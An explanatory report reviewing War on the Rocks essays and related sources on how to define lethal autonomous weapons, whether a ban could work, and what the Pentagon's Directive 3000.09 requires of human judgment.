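# War on the Rocks essays on lethal autonomous weapons and whether to ban them

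## What do the essays mean by an autonomous weapon?

An autonomous weapon is one that can pick out and attack targets by itself once a person has switched it on. Armed forces already own some, mostly defensive systems that shoot down missiles and rockets. Since 2014, governments have discussed at the United Nations whether to restrict or ban autonomous weapons in general. Officers, officials and scholars have argued over the same question in War on the Rocks, an American online publication on strategy, defense and foreign affairs. Part of their argument is over the word "autonomous", which writers apply both to devices as simple as a tripwire and to machines that learn.

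Ryan Evans began War on the Rocks as a podcast after returning to Washington from Afghanistan, and launched the website in July 2013. In *War on the Rocks 1st Anniversary Note*, Evans (2014) recalled wanting to bring a larger audience into the conversations about war that experienced people were having over drinks. According to War on the Rocks' *Editorial Guidelines for Pitching and Submitting*, the editors look for authors with military service, a government career or peer-reviewed publications, and they accept commentary but not news reporting. These criteria probably tilt the pool of authors toward people who have served in armed forces or studied them. The editors say their readers range from enlisted soldiers to admirals and cabinet secretaries. They promise on the site's *About* page not to impose conclusions on authors or readers, so each essay represents only its author's views.

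The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts or bans weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 member states decide by consensus. Non-governmental groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, in 2013. The coalition wants a new treaty on autonomous weapons. Supporters and opponents of such a treaty both appeal to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which requires fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive harm to civilians.

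### The American definition

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention ...". It still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still track the target, choose the moment to fire and steer itself to the point of impact, as many guided missiles do.

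Whether a weapon is autonomous depends largely on what counts as a "specific group" under the directive's glossary. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts, so a missile fired at it is semi-autonomous. A missile sent to destroy any tank of a certain model, wherever it finds one, is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific group.

The Pentagon first issued the policy in 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) observed that the revised version kept the old definition except for dropping the word "human" before "operator", so today's definition is essentially the one available to American authors in 2015. As the Congressional Research Service (2026) points out, it depends on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the weapon is. A crude weapon can therefore be autonomous and a very sophisticated one semi-autonomous. Many readers will find this counterintuitive, and two War on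 the Rocks essays from 2015 help explain why.

### What the word runs together

Paul Scharre, a former US Army infantryman, helped write the official definition as leader of the working group that drafted the 2012 directive. *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (Scharre 2015), written while he was at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, defines autonomy simply as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. He argues that people use the word for separate properties that can vary independently.

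One aspect of autonomy is the relationship between the machine and the person in charge of it. If the machine stops and waits for a person before continuing, the human is "in the loop". If it continues on its own while someone watches and can step in, the human is "on the loop", and if nobody can step in, the human is "out of the loop". The US Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships against missiles and aircraft, has a wartime mode with the crew on the loop.

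Scharre treats a machine's complexity as a separate question. He describes a range from "automatic" devices with a simple mechanical response, such as a mine, through "automated" ones that follow more elaborate rules, such as a self-driving car, to "autonomous" ones in the narrow sense, such as a robot that has taught itself to walk. He concedes that there are no clear boundaries between these categories.

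Finally, it matters which task people hand over to the machine. A toaster and a mine both work by a simple switch and need no human in the loop once activated, but only the mine kills people. A self-driving car steers autonomously, but a person chooses where it goes.

Scharre concludes that "full autonomy" is a meaningless term, since no machine will ever perform every military task alone and people will still choose the mission and set its limits. He prefers to ask which tasks a person does and which the machine does. This is clearer, and it avoids the mistake of treating autonomy as a single threshold that technology will one day cross. But people can choose the mission and set its limits and still let the weapon choose whom or what to attack, which is what the campaigners object to. A year earlier, in a post for the website Just Security, Scharre had said the right place to focus was the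 selection and engagement of specific targets. His War on the Rocks essay, which is about military robots in general, gives this much less prominence.

Adam Elkus, then a doctoral student in computational social science and a columnist for the publication, went further and proposed to stop arguing about autonomy. Elkus was responding to Matthew Hipple, who had written in War on the Rocks that opponents of "killer robots" had already lost the debate. In War on the Rocks' *Secret Agent Man*, Elkus agrees that autonomy as the opponents define it has existed for a very long time, but puts this down to the looseness of the term, which could have at least four meanings:

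- a program's ability to reason about alternatives and choose among them, using what it perceives
- a program's ability to act at all without human intervention
- the biological sense, a capacity to manage one's dealings with the world so as to stay alive
- the popular sense, a program that runs and carries out decisions without human intervention

The second and fourth of these are hard to tell apart. They seem to differ in the word "decisions", since Elkus remarks that not all action results from a decision, and that robots can produce seemingly sophisticated behavior from a collection of simple, fixed routines.

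Elkus points out that anyone can write a program of a few lines and leave it running unsupervised on the internet. An onlooker might call it autonomous, though it has hardly any intelligence, so the absence of a human is little evidence of how clever the software is. In a war, a simple loop that acts regardless of what is happening around it would be just as unwelcome as a system too complex to understand. A program with every response written in advance behaves as its author expects until it meets a situation the author did not foresee. A program that weighs options against a goal can cope with more situations, but it may choose a way of reaching the goal that its owner would never have wanted.

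In Elkus's view, people really want to know whether the machine will obey the laws of war, whether it can tell a civilian from an insurgent, and who will answer for its mistakes. Elkus calls these questions of authority, trust and delegation, and frames them with the computer science term "agent", meaning software that controls its own internal state and outward behavior. Economists have long studied "principal-agent problems", the many reasons why someone who delegates a job may regret it. Officers know the difficulty from experience, because a good subordinate has to react to emergencies without losing sight of the orders. Elkus also likens the choice to Cold War debates over whether to decentralize control of military units, including nuclear ones. Decentralizing would help them survive an attack but raise the risk of accidental war. On this view, people should ask how much authority to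 give a weapon, for which job and in what surroundings.

### A ship's gun and a missile that searches

Neither essay examines a particular weapon in detail, but Scharre's earlier post, *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force*, provides what a reader needs to do so.

A warship's defensive gun in automatic mode, for example, fires at any incoming threat that fits its set parameters. The crew switches the mode on, watches, and can shut the system down. Scharre warns that operators supervising a system this way may not realize it is malfunctioning until it has fired at the wrong thing. Militaries accept the risk because an incoming missile can leave too little time for a person to approve each shot.

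The Harpy, an Israeli weapon that its makers have sold to Turkey, South Korea, India and China, is closer to a small one-way aircraft than to an ordinary missile. The person who launches it sends it to an area that probably contains enemy radars, without knowing which one it will attack. It circles, searches, and dives into a radar that meets its criteria.

In Scharre's scheme, the gun and the Harpy are similarly complex, since both follow rules that people wrote beforehand, and he notes that the Harpy's technology is not particularly complicated. Both also select and attack targets. They differ in their relationship to humans, because the gun's crew is on the loop and the Harpy's is out of it. They also differ in ways that the three dimensions capture poorly, above all in how far and for how long the weapon roams. The gun covers the air around one ship and targets objects flying toward it.

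Elkus's four meanings are less useful for telling the two weapons apart. Neither weapon reasons about alternatives in any rich sense, and both act without intervention. The biological meaning does not fit at all for a weapon that destroys itself to succeed. The question about delegation is much more useful. A captain who switches on the gun delegates a narrow decision, for a short time, in a place the crew can see. Whoever launches the Harpy delegates the choice of target across a wide area, and has to trust that everything there that looks like an enemy radar is one, and that no one who should be spared is standing next to it.

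The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons can be fine. An anti-radar missile that a pilot fires at one known radar may have a seeker that works the same way as the Harpy's, but the missile is semi-autonomous because the pilot has chosen the target. Scharre says the Harpy differs in its longer flight, its wider field of view and the intention of the person who launches it.

### What a ban would cover

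A treaty banning "autonomous weapons" would cover very different weapons depending on which of these definitions it used. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes the law of armed conflict, proposed a further option in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It asked states to keep a broad definition, retain the prohibitions already in the text under negotiation (such as the one on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit), and add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The last row of the table shows only that added ban.

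| A ban on | Ship's gun in automatic mode | Harpy searching for radars | Missile fired at a chosen radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons that select and engage targets after activation (US definition) | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| Weapons that nobody can stop after launch | Allowed | Banned | Banned, if the pilot cannot recall it |
| Weapons that learn or direct themselves in ways their code does not reveal | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
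| Autonomous weapons that target people (the ICRC's proposed addition) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

A ban based on the US definition would take away a gun that sailors rely on for defense and that few people have asked them to give up. A ban on weapons that cannot be recalled would allow the gun but prohibit many ordinary missiles. Scharre warned in 2014 against a standard of human control so high that weapons "to which no one presently objects" fail to meet it. A ban limited to machines that learn would not cover any weapon in the table, even the one that most resembles what campaigners fear. Elkus's proposal is not in the table because it does not define a category of weapons to ban. It could support limits on how people use a weapon, but a treaty must specify which weapons those limits apply to.

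States have usually handled the problem by defining autonomous weapons broadly and then making exceptions. The Pentagon's directive excludes mines altogether. Most other autonomous weapons must pass a special senior review, but the directive exempts supervised systems that defend crewed ships against incoming attacks. The ICRC takes a similar approach. In addition to its prohibitions, it wants to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, military radars and warships. Both the gun and the Harpy could meet that limit, subject to the rest of the law. Someone who defines autonomous weapons broadly therefore doesn't necessarily want a broad ban, but a narrow definition does exclude some weapons from any rule based on it.

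On 4 September 2026, the CCW states agreed on the basic elements of their own definition of "lethal autonomous weapon systems", the name they use in the talks, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the negotiations, had explained before the agreement that a formation military personnel have themselves identified is a specific group of targets, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He said that a system remains within the definition if people give it only a class of targets and it determines which ones to attack. This is almost the same as the Pentagon's distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank.

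The chair, in den Bosch, said that a system's capabilities are what matter, and that the group had declined to adopt proposals based on what a system was designed to do. Scharre, by contrast, gives great weight to intended use. He uses the example of the American sensor fuzed weapon, which scatters small heat-seeking charges over a group of vehicles. It is semi-autonomous when a pilot releases it over tanks the pilot has seen, but if a pilot released it blindly over an area, it would be choosing its own targets. A test of capability could place that weapon, and perhaps some anti-radar missiles, inside the definition however carefully pilots use them. The advantage of such a test is that outsiders can examine what a weapon can do more easily than what its owner intends to do with it.

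### Can a commander delegate to software?

Elkus ends by comparing the decision to field an armed machine with the decision to send frightened and excited 18- and 19-year-olds into battle with rifles. In both cases, he argues, the question is whether "our agents" will do the job with acceptable military and ethical consequences. The comparison works well as a way of thinking about trust. A commander gives a new soldier limited tasks at first, and more freedom after training and observation. The Pentagon requires these weapons to be tested under realistic conditions, which serves a similar purpose for software.

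It is much weaker on responsibility. A soldier who shoots a prisoner can stand trial, even if the commander gave a lawful order and took every care. A soldier can also refuse an unlawful order, and knows that punishment may follow a crime. Software has no duties and can't be deterred by punishment. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 draft from the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, says that humanitarian law binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not machines", and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Elkus lists accountability among the things people want, but treats it as one more matter of delegation. When a commander delegates to software instead of a person, one fewer person may have to answer for the result.

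People disagree about whether this leaves a gap in the law. The commander, the state and perhaps the designer remain answerable for their own decisions, and human soldiers also cause accidents for which no court would convict anyone. The hard case is when everyone acted with reasonable care and the weapon still attacked something no one meant it to attack. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots told the CCW group that real accountability requires "meaningful human control", the campaign's standard for how far people must direct the use of force.

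In the examples of the gun and the Harpy, the difficulty of judging people's responsibility seems to depend on what they have delegated. An inquiry can identify the mistake of a captain who leaves the gun in automatic mode while friendly aircraft are approaching. It is harder to judge a person who launched a Harpy toward a plausible area an hour before it struck the wrong radar, unless a rule sets out how much that person had to know in advance. The December draft contains such a rule, forbidding the use of these weapons where people cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. It also directs states to restrict the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. An officer might limit a subordinate's orders in the same terms, so Elkus's question still applies under the draft, but only people are responsible for answering it.

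## Can a ban work, and would it be wise?

Some writers in War on the Rocks have predicted that armed forces would ignore a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons, meaning a treaty that prohibits them before they come into wide use. They argue that such weapons already exist, that military necessity will override objections to them, and that America's rivals will not keep to any agreement.

In the essay Elkus was answering, US naval officer Matthew Hipple based his argument on existing weapons and military necessity. This report's only source for that essay is Elkus's short summary in War on the Rocks. Hipple explained his reasoning at more length in *Autonomous Weapons* (2017), published in the online journal The Strategy Bridge.

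### Are the weapons already here?

Hipple begins with war dogs, which armies have used since at least 600 BC and which, in Hipple's view, meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. Dogs are also harder to control than machines, because training only partly suppresses their instincts. Hipple then turns to the Hewitt-Sperry Automatic Airplane of the First World War, a radar-guided glide bomb of 1944, and today's loitering munitions, such as the Harpy. Newer weapons combine several kinds of sensor image, so they should tell targets apart better than older missiles that home in on heat or a radar echo. Hipple concludes that Western campaigns against killer robots will only hold the West back and lead to deaths, while China and Russia carry on.

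Some of these examples do not fit. The Automatic Airplane was a flying bomb that came down after a preset distance, so it did not select a target, and an aircrew chose which ship to attack with the glide bomb. Loitering munitions are a better example. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, says in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. Hipple is therefore right under the broad American definition.

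A ban could still be worthwhile. Governments banned chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines after armies had used them for decades. Hipple's argument does rule out a preemptive ban on ships' defensive guns and radar-hunting drones, but many supporters of a treaty do not want to ban those anyway. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for a ban, argues in Issues in Science and Technology's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that it would not cover antimissile defenses because their targets are not people. Future of Life Institute's *Top Myths and Facts on Human Control of Autonomous Weapons* makes the same argument. In ICRC's *Key opportunity to prevent development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the Red Cross also says it is not seeking a ban on all autonomous weapons. A December 2026 post on its law blog, ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026),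 repeated the call for a narrower ban.

For a ban limited to weapons that target people, the relevant evidence is whether machines have already chosen people to attack.

### Libya and Ukraine

The best-known claim of an autonomous attack comes from Libya. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts described how the Tripoli government's forces had pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops a year earlier. The panel wrote that combat drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter with an explosive charge, had hunted down the troops and their convoys. It added that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. But a person can also fly a Kargu-2 by remote control, and the panel did not establish which mode was used or identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 operating on its own. Brookings' *Applying arms control frameworks to autonomous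 weapons* rightly says only that a drone "may have" attacked people autonomously.

The reports of a Ukrainian test are more specific, but they rely on one man's account. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) identifies a New Scientist article of 10 June 2026 as the original report. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told the magazine about the test during a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He said that around mid-2024, ten quadcopters flew to the front near Chasiv Yar and switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they were to find and attack any target in a set area.

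The deaths are inferred from what pilots saw afterwards. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), relaying the American site Ars Technica, reports that they flew other drones over the area and saw "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Ukraine officially fields no weapons that select and attack targets without a human. By November, Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) was presenting the deaths of at least two soldiers as fact. The claim is plausible because the technology is not exotic, but it still depends on Kokhanovskyy's account.

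The New York Times reported that a Russian drone with an experimental AI guidance system exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three civilians. Its sources were Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who had examined the wreckage, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The drone had no link to an operator and steered with a small Nvidia computer. Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that the computer is not on sale in Russia but is available through resale markets.

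It is less clear than the headlines suggest that this drone was autonomous in the American sense. Its operators had set it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station, but it hit a building. If they chose those particular tanks, the software was only navigating to a target that people had selected. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks they instead chose a category of target. Either way, a ban on weapons that target people would not have covered the drone, because its targets were fuel tanks. The Red Cross's proposal to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature probably would have covered it.

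### The Russian robots of 2018

This is far from what Brecher, Niemi and Hill (2016) expected in their War on the Rocks essay *My Droneski Just Ate Your Ethics*. Joseph Brecher was a retired Army colonel, Heath Niemi a serving one and Andrew Hill a professor at the US Army War College. They wrote that American soldiers might meet battalions of Russian "Avtonomnyy", or autonomous machines, in 2018. They predicted that Western governments would still be haggling over the wording of their legal constraints.

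No such battalions appeared. Russia tested an armed robot vehicle, the Uran-9, in Syria in 2018, but operators drove it by remote control and repeatedly lost contact with it. Eight years later, the Russian weapon that made the news was a single experimental drone. The prediction about governments haggling has been more accurate.

The essay's argument does not depend on the date, however. It describes a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Here, two combatants choose between full autonomy and human control. Neither likes full autonomy, since people might lose control of the machines. But a machine that doesn't have to wait for approval acts faster, and it keeps working when the enemy disrupts communications. A side that keeps human control therefore risks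 a decisive defeat if the other side does not.

What they describe is closer to an assurance game, in which each side would keep human control if it could be sure the other would too. Some invented numbers show the difference. They give the value of each outcome to the United States:

| | Rival keeps human control | Rival adopts full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| United States keeps human control | 3 | 0 |
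| United States adopts full autonomy | 2 | 1 |

If Washington expects its rival to keep human control over its weapons, it does best to show the same restraint, because mutual restraint is worth 3 to it and abandoning restraint alone is worth 2. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice whenever the chance of the rival's restraint is above one half. If showing restraint alone meant a crushing defeat, worth −8 instead of 0, that chance would have to be above 90 percent. In a true prisoner's dilemma the 2 would be larger than the 3, and Washington would do better to abandon restraint even if it were certain of the rival's.

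The authors' account of what both sides want implies that a treaty could work if each side could check on the other. They come close to saying this when they credit better information for the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow. Yet they want the United States to build fully autonomous weapons first, for leverage, and to reject any binding instrument that bans them outright. They admit that an arms race would make the weapons more complex and a loss of control more likely.

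Their case is stronger if rivals want something different. They quote Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, who suspected that authoritarian governments see people as weaknesses and so tend toward full automation. A government whose first choice is to be the only one with such weapons does face a prisoner's dilemma, and will keep to a treaty only if it would probably lose more than it gained by cheating.

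Violations of a ban would be hard to detect. American and Soviet inspectors could count missiles, but a drone that waits for a person's approval one week might attack without it the next. According to Small Wars Journal, a software update can greatly expand what a weapon does after an army has bought it. Building American autonomous weapons would not solve this problem, since Washington would learn little from its own weapons about how a rival has set theirs.

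Six days later, Kevin Schieman, an Army officer, answered the three authors in War on the Rocks with *Killer Robots* (Schieman, 2016). Schieman argues that treaties and the laws of war serve American interests, but does not call for a ban. The essay also corrects their reading of the Pentagon's directive, which they thought restricted fully autonomous weapons to non-lethal force. The directive allowed lethal ones if two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved them before development and again before fielding, and the secretary of defense could waive most of this in an emergency. Schieman considers slow procurement a more serious handicap than ethics, and asks whether, if authoritarian regimes really do develop weapons faster, that would justify giving up democracy.

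Schieman also doubted that full autonomy offered a clear advantage over weapons under human supervision, and warned that enemies could corrupt it with cyber or electronic attacks. Events have supported Schieman on timing and partly supported Brecher and colleagues on communications, because jamming in Ukraine has given both armies a reason to let software take over when the link fails. But a drone can also cope with jamming by flying itself to a target its operator picked, without choosing whom to kill. Armies may therefore come to need a great deal of autonomy without needing the weapons that a narrow ban would cover.

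### What supporters want from a ban

The fullest arguments for a ban come from outside War on the Rocks. Human Rights Watch's *Robots Aren’t Better Soldiers than Humans* (2020) objects to letting machines make any life-and-death decisions, whether in war, policing or border control, because this could dehumanize violence further. It also warns that programmers, manufacturers and soldiers could all escape liability for unlawful deaths. The campaigners' statement to the UN talks, Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Options for Future Work* (2019), rejects anything less than binding law, including political declarations, codes of conduct and collections of military "best practices".

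Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when an enemy jams a drone, people can be held liable only for what they did before launch. International criminal law requires intent, so prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose drone unforeseeably killed someone where nobody was watching. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants a treaty that puts enforceable duties on states and makes the companies that build these systems liable.

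A treaty could do both without banning anything, so this is a better argument for rules on responsibility than for a ban. A ban would still make prosecution easier if states also made breaching it a crime. A prosecutor would then have to show that a commander knowingly launched an illegal weapon, which is simpler than showing what the commander expected it to hit.

In *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (2016), Frank Sauer acknowledged that autonomy had military benefits, but argued that governments could still practice preventive arms control because only precursors of the weapons existed. Scharre disagreed in *Time* the following year, writing that countries that ban a weapon that does not yet exist must give up a tool that might defend them and save lives, and that they might lose a war if a rival cheats.

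The opportunity Sauer saw for a ban is smaller now but may not be gone. Kokhanovskyy described one trial, and a Ukrainian commander told reporters that the unit's pilots use only semi-autonomous drones. There is little public evidence that any army yet depends on machines to pick out people, and governments give up a weapon more easily before their armies depend on it.

### Which bans have held?

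Brecher and colleagues argue that self-interest defeats treaties, and cite two naval agreements that restricted submarine warfare in the 1930s. Under these, submarine crews had to bring the people on a merchant ship to safety before sinking it. Germany and the United States both abandoned the rule once they were at war.

Their other example is mistaken. They say the United States accepted limits on mines and cluster munitions in the Ottawa Treaty. The United States never joined that treaty, which bans only anti-personnel mines, or the separate treaty on cluster munitions. It did restrict its own use of mines for some years, but through national policy.

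Submarines are only one case. Scharre and Megan Lamberth compared many past attempts at arms control in a 2022 study for the think tank CNAS. They count the submarine rules as a failure and the ban on blinding lasers as a success. They argue that states are more likely to want a ban when a weapon seems horrible and has little military value, and that whether the ban works depends on how clear the rule is, whether states can comply and check on each other, and how many of them have to take part.

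The main powers entered the Second World War with stocks of poison gas but did not use it against each other's armies in Europe. "No gas" was a simple rule, each side could see at once if the other broke it, and each could retaliate. By contrast, the submarine rule required crews to surface and give up the surprise they depended on.

Campaigners often cite blinding lasers because states banned them in 1995, before any army had used them widely. Governments agreed to that ban easily because they thought the weapon cruel and saw no military need for it, whereas they do see a need for autonomy.

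The treaties banning mines and cluster munitions are the usual precedents for a treaty without the great powers. Human Rights Watch's *Need for and Elements of a New Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020) argues that the stigma from a treaty can influence states and armed groups that never join. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) accepts that this happened with those weapons but doubts it would happen again. Mines and cluster munitions had harmed civilians around the world for decades, whereas autonomous weapons are still in development, and the countries developing them would probably not join.

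The stigma against cluster munitions and landmines has also weakened. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and since 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the mine treaty because they fear Russia. These countries would have been a better example for Brecher and colleagues than the United States, which never joined the treaty.

By Scharre and Lamberth's tests, a ban on autonomous weapons in general looks unpromising, because armies value many of them and have relied on some for decades. A ban on only those that target people looks more promising because the rule is fairly simple and armies would give up less, although states would have to decide how it applies to a weapon that targets tanks with crews inside. This narrower ban would be no easier to verify. It would also need very wide support, because the parts for a drone that targets people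 are cheap and export controls did not keep an Nvidia computer out of the one in Zaporizhzhia. The most likely benefit is restraint among states that would rather not use such weapons and want some assurance that their neighbors won't either. The ban would do much less to stop a government that expects to win by cheating.

### Would a ban cost civilian lives?

Robert Work objects to a ban on moral grounds, whether or not rivals would obey it. Breaking Defense (2019) quotes him calling the campaigners' position "immoral" because, he argues, they would accept more dead soldiers and civilians now to prevent a weapon that may never exist. The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman had made a calmer version of the argument in The New Republic's *Armed Robots*. They argued that states should fight with the least harmful means they have, and that these may at some point include autonomous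 weapons, so it would be wrong to ban research before anyone knows the benefits.

Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, attacks the assumption that humans alone have the understanding and compassion needed to obey the laws of war. Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, two critics of the weapons, reply in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025). They welcome Heller's insistence on seeing soldiers as they are, with cognitive and moral flaws, but reject Heller's stance on the weapons.

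Heller has a point that compassion is a poor test. Frightened soldiers kill civilians, and a machine does not panic or take revenge. But Work, Anderson and Waxman compare today's soldiers with machines that somebody may build later. Total harm also depends on how often armies attack. If autonomy halved the civilian deaths in each strike but made strikes three times as common, total civilian deaths would rise by half. Brecher and colleagues themselves worry that low-risk robots would make military interventions more attractive.

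Many of the benefits do not require a machine that chooses its targets. Software that recognizes an ambulance could call off an attack that a person had ordered, and better guidance could bring a missile closer to the target a person had picked. A ban on weapons that select people would permit both. It would lead to more civilian deaths only where a machine chose human targets better than a person with the same sensors and software. That may happen one day, most likely when a person has no time to decide or no working link to the weapon. The Ukrainian test provides no evidence either way, since the drones were to attack anything they found and the reports don't make clear how well they chose targets compared with human pilots.

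## Must a human approve each attack?

Senior American defense officials sometimes say that US policy requires a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each attack. In his War on the Rocks essay *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) replies that it does not. He worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the policy, Directive 3000.09, during the Biden administration, so he knows what the drafters meant but is also defending his own office's work.

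The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz takes this to mean that an informed person must decide to use force before a weapon attacks, and must answer for the result. That person does not have to approve each target or even know which targets the weapon will find.

### Three myths about the directive

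Horowitz worries that misreadings of the Department of Defense directive discourage the armed forces from developing weapons it allows. One misreading is that it bans some or all autonomous weapons. The directive bans none, not even those that target people, but most autonomous weapons must pass the two senior reviews Schieman described, one before formal development and one before fielding. In the first, when the weapon is still largely a design, officials check that it allows for human judgment and keeps attacks within the time and area the commander intends. In the second, they check that realistic tests have confirmed this and that programmers can quickly correct unwanted behavior.

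Horowitz says that non-lethal systems and those that protect bases and ships are exempt from these reviews, but the text exempts only some of each. A defensive weapon is exempt only if an operator supervises it and it fires at objects, so a gun that automatically shot people approaching a base would need both approvals. A non-lethal weapon is exempt only if it acts on objects without physical force, as a jammer does. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt too, unless they also have a mode in which they choose targets themselves.

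Horowitz is right about the second myth, since the words "human in the loop" do not appear in the directive. He says the drafters left them out on purpose. In their 2022 nuclear policy, American officials promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decisions on nuclear weapons, so they can write such a rule when they want one. But the directive doesn't define "appropriate," as Human Rights Watch complained in its 2023 review, so Horowitz's explanation of the term is his own reading. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment varies with the circumstances.

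The third myth Horowitz lists is that the directive regulates research, experiments and prototypes. He is right that the senior reviews start later, but he goes too far in saying that nothing in the directive regulates this work. It applies to the design and testing of weapons as well as their use, and sets standards for both. A prototype may also need senior approval if the armed forces use it operationally, because the directive counts that as fielding. This could matter in a long war, when armies tend to send experimental weapons straight to the front.

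It is unclear how often the Pentagon has carried out these reviews, which it can still waive in an emergency. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon had not yet required any weapon to go through the process, and when campaigners asked in 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. Without published decisions to show what the Pentagon considers appropriate, outsiders have to rely on examples such as the four that Horowitz provides.

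### Four weapons, from a ship's gun to a tank

The Phalanx, which the US Navy has used since 1980, is a ship's defensive gun with an automatic mode. A commander has already judged that the ship may use the gun to defend itself. The operator normally controls it directly, but switches to automatic mode after judging that there are too many threats for a person to track. The crew can still turn the mode off, but a burst may be over before anyone can react.

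Horowitz's next example is a future air-to-air missile, fired where the enemy has cut communications. A commander authorizes the use of force and an operator launches the missile. It then turns on its seeker, looks for a target using computer vision, and steers into what it finds. Nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz argues that people make the same decisions when they fire an existing radar-guided missile such as the AIM-120, and that the only difference is a smarter seeker.

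The comparison holds if the pilot has already picked out an enemy aircraft, as pilots usually do with an AIM-120. If the pilot lets the missile choose among the aircraft in an area, as with the Harpy, the pilot has decided much less. Horowitz does not say which case he means. The missile is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's AI principles, which the directive incorporates. They call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Perhaps a missile that could abort its own attack would satisfy them.

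The third weapon is a drone. The US Air Force is developing "collaborative combat aircraft", which fly alongside a crewed fighter whose pilot oversees their use of force. Horowitz imagines a later version authorized to attack enemy bombers in a war zone. Its software would have passed the Pentagon's tests, and a commander would have approved its use for the mission. The aircraft would then fire missiles at bombers as it identified them, with no further human decision. Horowitz does not mention whether anyone could call it back. He holds the commander accountable for whatever it attacks.

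Horowitz thinks an autonomous tank would be among the hardest weapons to build and test, because it could meet so many different circumstances and targets. He expects such a tank to have narrow missions and a lot of human oversight unless AI improves substantially. That oversight would let people exercise judgment during the battle as well as before it. They could presumably stop the tank as long as their link to it worked, but they couldn't stop a shell it had already fired.

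His rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to see how autonomous weapons could work without reducing human accountability. He finds it easier to imagine software working reliably against ships and planes than against individual people, whom it would have to sort into combatants and civilians.

How often a drone attacks the wrong target depends partly on its surroundings. Suppose a hypothetical drone's software recognizes 95 percent of enemy bombers and mistakes 1 percent of other large aircraft for bombers. In airspace that contains only 20 bombers, it would attack 19 of them. In airspace that contains 2 bombers and 200 other large aircraft, the same software would attack about two bombers and two other aircraft.

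Software can also become less accurate when an army uses it in a new place. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to regulate military AI, gives the example of Maven, the Pentagon's software for analyzing drone and satellite images. Its developers had trained it on images from Afghanistan, and it was of little use in Ukraine until they added Ukrainian ones. The directive partly addresses this by requiring new reviews when an approved weapon's targets or surroundings change substantially.

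### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British disarmament group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and called for such control over "individual attacks". Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, tried to give it more content. Heather Roff was a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University, and Richard Moyes ran Article 36. They start from two premises: most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and a person who presses "fire" because a computer suggests it, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. They then list what control requires:

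- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the place where it will operate
- timely human action, and the potential to intervene in time
- people who are accountable to a certain standard

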